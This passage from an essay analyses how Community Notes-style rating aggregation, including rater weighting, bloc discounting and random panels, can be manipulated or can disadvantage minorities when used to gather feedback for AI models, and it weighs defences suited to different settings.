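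This works well if the participants mostly agree and a few of them clicked the wrong button. But suppose 100 participants each compare A with B once, and 60 sincerely choose A while 40 sincerely choose B. Ordinary fitting predicts that A wins 60% of the time. For any λ below 0.6, the corrected version predicts 1 − 2λ/3, which is 67% when λ is 0.5 and 80% when λ is 0.3. The method treats the 40 choices for B as partly mistaken because the other 60 contradict them, so it is much easier to justify for factual questions than for moral or political ones.

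### Requiring support from opposed camps

Community Notes tries to resist both majorities and fakes by looking for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. X codes each rating as 0, 0.5 or 1 and predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n.$$

Here μ is a constant for the whole site and i_u is the user's general generosity. The numbers f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which X estimates from the ratings alone. The term i_n measures how helpful people find the note whatever their viewpoint. In the core version, X shows a note if i_n is above 0.40. When only one side supports a note, the viewpoint term accounts for most of that support in the fitted model, and i_n stays low.

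Once the users' positions are fixed, fitting a note amounts to drawing a straight line through its ratings, with viewpoint on the horizontal axis. The line's height at the midpoint determines i_n. Suppose the sixty and the forty sit equally far from the midpoint on opposite sides and rate the three answers at their true values. If μ is 0.17, roughly its value on X, and we ignore the small penalties in the fit, A scores 0.18, B scores 0.33 and C scores 0.48, so only C passes.

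Group size doesn't affect this calculation, so adding 21 fake copies of the forty leaves B at 0.33. To raise B, an attacker has to infiltrate the sixty. Twelve accounts that had always rated like the sixty and then gave B a 1 would raise it above 0.40.

Selvam and colleagues show that such infiltration is feasible. They simulated 100 accounts, each of which rated 100 existing notes as someone with an assigned viewpoint would. The accounts ended up spread across most of the scale. From those positions, fewer than ten ratings could push 7.0% of the notes with below-median scores over the threshold, or 10.7% if the accounts could reach more extreme positions. None of the notes that X had scored as clearly unhelpful were this easy to promote. They also found that a hostile rating can sometimes help a note. If a note's supporters are all on one side, a "not helpful" rating from someone further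 out on the same side tilts the line and raises its midpoint. The simulations covered only the core formula, so X's other safeguards should make a real attack harder.

Attackers can also block notes. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated raters who marked down helpful notes from one political side. When these made up about 20% of all raters, none of the targeted notes appeared, while the other side's notes were unaffected. Under less favourable conditions, 5% of raters could suppress nine-tenths of the targeted notes. Attackers need fewer fake members to sway a smaller camp's ratings. In the example, twelve fake minority members would push C below the threshold by rating it 0, and if the minority had only ten members, three would be enough.

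Even without an attack, a view that only one group holds cannot pass. B would fall short even if the forty rated it at 1. X can show nothing when raters disagree, but a chatbot has to answer. Without C, neither A nor B would pass, and the developer would need another rule for what the model does. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation across languages, makes the related point that such systems may neglect claims that are verifiably true but contentious. In the data that Andreou and Sirivianos analysed, X published 27% of notes about scams but only 7% of notes about immigration.

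A single scale can also misrepresent who disagrees with whom. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted a version with two scales to 213 million ratings, and interpret the second as trust in institutions. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that divided people least on the second scale and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Some of the unpublished notes may be less helpful, and the researchers found that adding a scale without changing the threshold would not get them published. But the one-scale model gives these notes a low score without recording that a particular group valued them.

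### Judging raters by whether they agree

X also assesses its raters, who since September 2022 have earned the right to write notes partly by agreeing with the eventual outcomes. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found that after this change the share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved towards the centre. They see this as evidence that people began to rate strategically. The site also changed owners that October, which may explain some of the shift, although users who had joined before the new policy moved more than those who joined afterwards.

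*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) is more favourable about how X's scoring affects behaviour, as its title indicates. The two findings may partly describe the same change in ratings, because a minority member who has come to see the other side's point can leave the same ratings as one who has learned to hide their opinion.

Checking how often raters agree with the outcome is also an unreliable way to catch attackers. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, X's filter removed raters whose ratings matched the outcome less than two-thirds of the time. The filter worked while dishonest raters were rare but failed once they made up about 12% of raters, because by then they had changed the outcomes it checked ratings against.

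Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable they are, given their own viewpoint and generosity. A rater who consistently disagrees with the majority keeps full influence, while an erratic rater loses some. This weighting predicted new ratings better than X's method did. However, in the attack by Selvam and colleagues, the accounts' ratings all followed a formula, which would make those accounts unusually predictable. The proposal protects sincere minorities better than rewarding agreement does, but it would probably need a separate defence against fake accounts.

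### Discounting votes that move together

A developer can count accounts that repeatedly vote alike as fewer people. One possible rule counts a bloc of m participants as √m. A bloc of 40 people would then count as 6.3, and adding 21 fake accounts would raise this only to 7.8.

How this affects the minority depends on whether the majority also votes as a bloc. If the sixty do, they count as 7.7 people, and the minority's share rises from 40% to 45%. But if the sixty disagree with each other about many other questions, so that only the forty look coordinated, the minority's share falls to about 10%. Communities often agree because their members have had the same experiences or hold the same faith. Blind users, for example, would look like a bloc on any question about screen readers, where their judgement is worth more than most people's.

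X looks for accounts whose ratings are suspiciously correlated. It may drop their ratings, or recalculate the scores without them to see which notes change most. Selvam and colleagues expect this to expose attackers who use the same accounts on many notes. But the patterns are hard to interpret. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that some notes lost support, and were no longer displayed, because of raters whose views differed from those of the original supporters. According to the paper, this could be honest disagreement working as intended, or coordinated and ideologically motivated rating.

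A better test would compare votes on unrelated subjects. People who agree about screen readers will probably disagree about taxes, whereas accounts run by one script may agree about both. An attacker could add random disagreement to avoid detection, and a close religious community might still look suspicious. The test also requires a record of each person's opinions on many subjects, which is more sensitive than any single ballot. It is safer to ask voters whose answers are correlated for further proof of identity than to discount their votes automatically.

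### Matching the defence to the setting

Thumbs-up buttons and other open feedback are the hardest to protect, because accounts are easy to create and the developer knows little about the people behind them. Equal weights and comparison with a random sample are sensible precautions. Trimming and cross-camp rules would add protection, but they would disadvantage minorities in the ways described above. It would be better not to use open feedback to settle contested questions. Such feedback can still alert a developer to faults. If several users report that the model's tables don't work with a screen reader, the developer can test the claim, however many people sent it.

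Contracts and payments already identify most hired raters, so carelessness is usually a bigger problem than fake identities. On factual prompts, developers can catch careless raters with questions that have known answers, and methods that tolerate corrupted data also make sense. On contested prompts, developers should check whether each rater answers consistently over time, for instance by repeating a comparison some weeks later. Dismissing raters who disagree with other raters would give the rest the same reason to conform that Alimohammadi and colleagues describe on X.

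With a panel invited at random, the developer can use the rules that are most generous to minorities. If organisers draw names from an outside list, check each person's identity once and give everyone a single ballot, an attacker can no longer install B by opening accounts. The developer can then average everyone's ratings without trimming them, or consider helping the worst-off group, which would be reckless in an open poll. Members can still exaggerate, and pressure groups may try to contact them. Organisers can also invite extra members of very small groups, so that chance doesn't leave a group out, and give each one less weight. This means asking people about disability or religion before choosing them, and some of the people organisers most need to reach may refuse to say.
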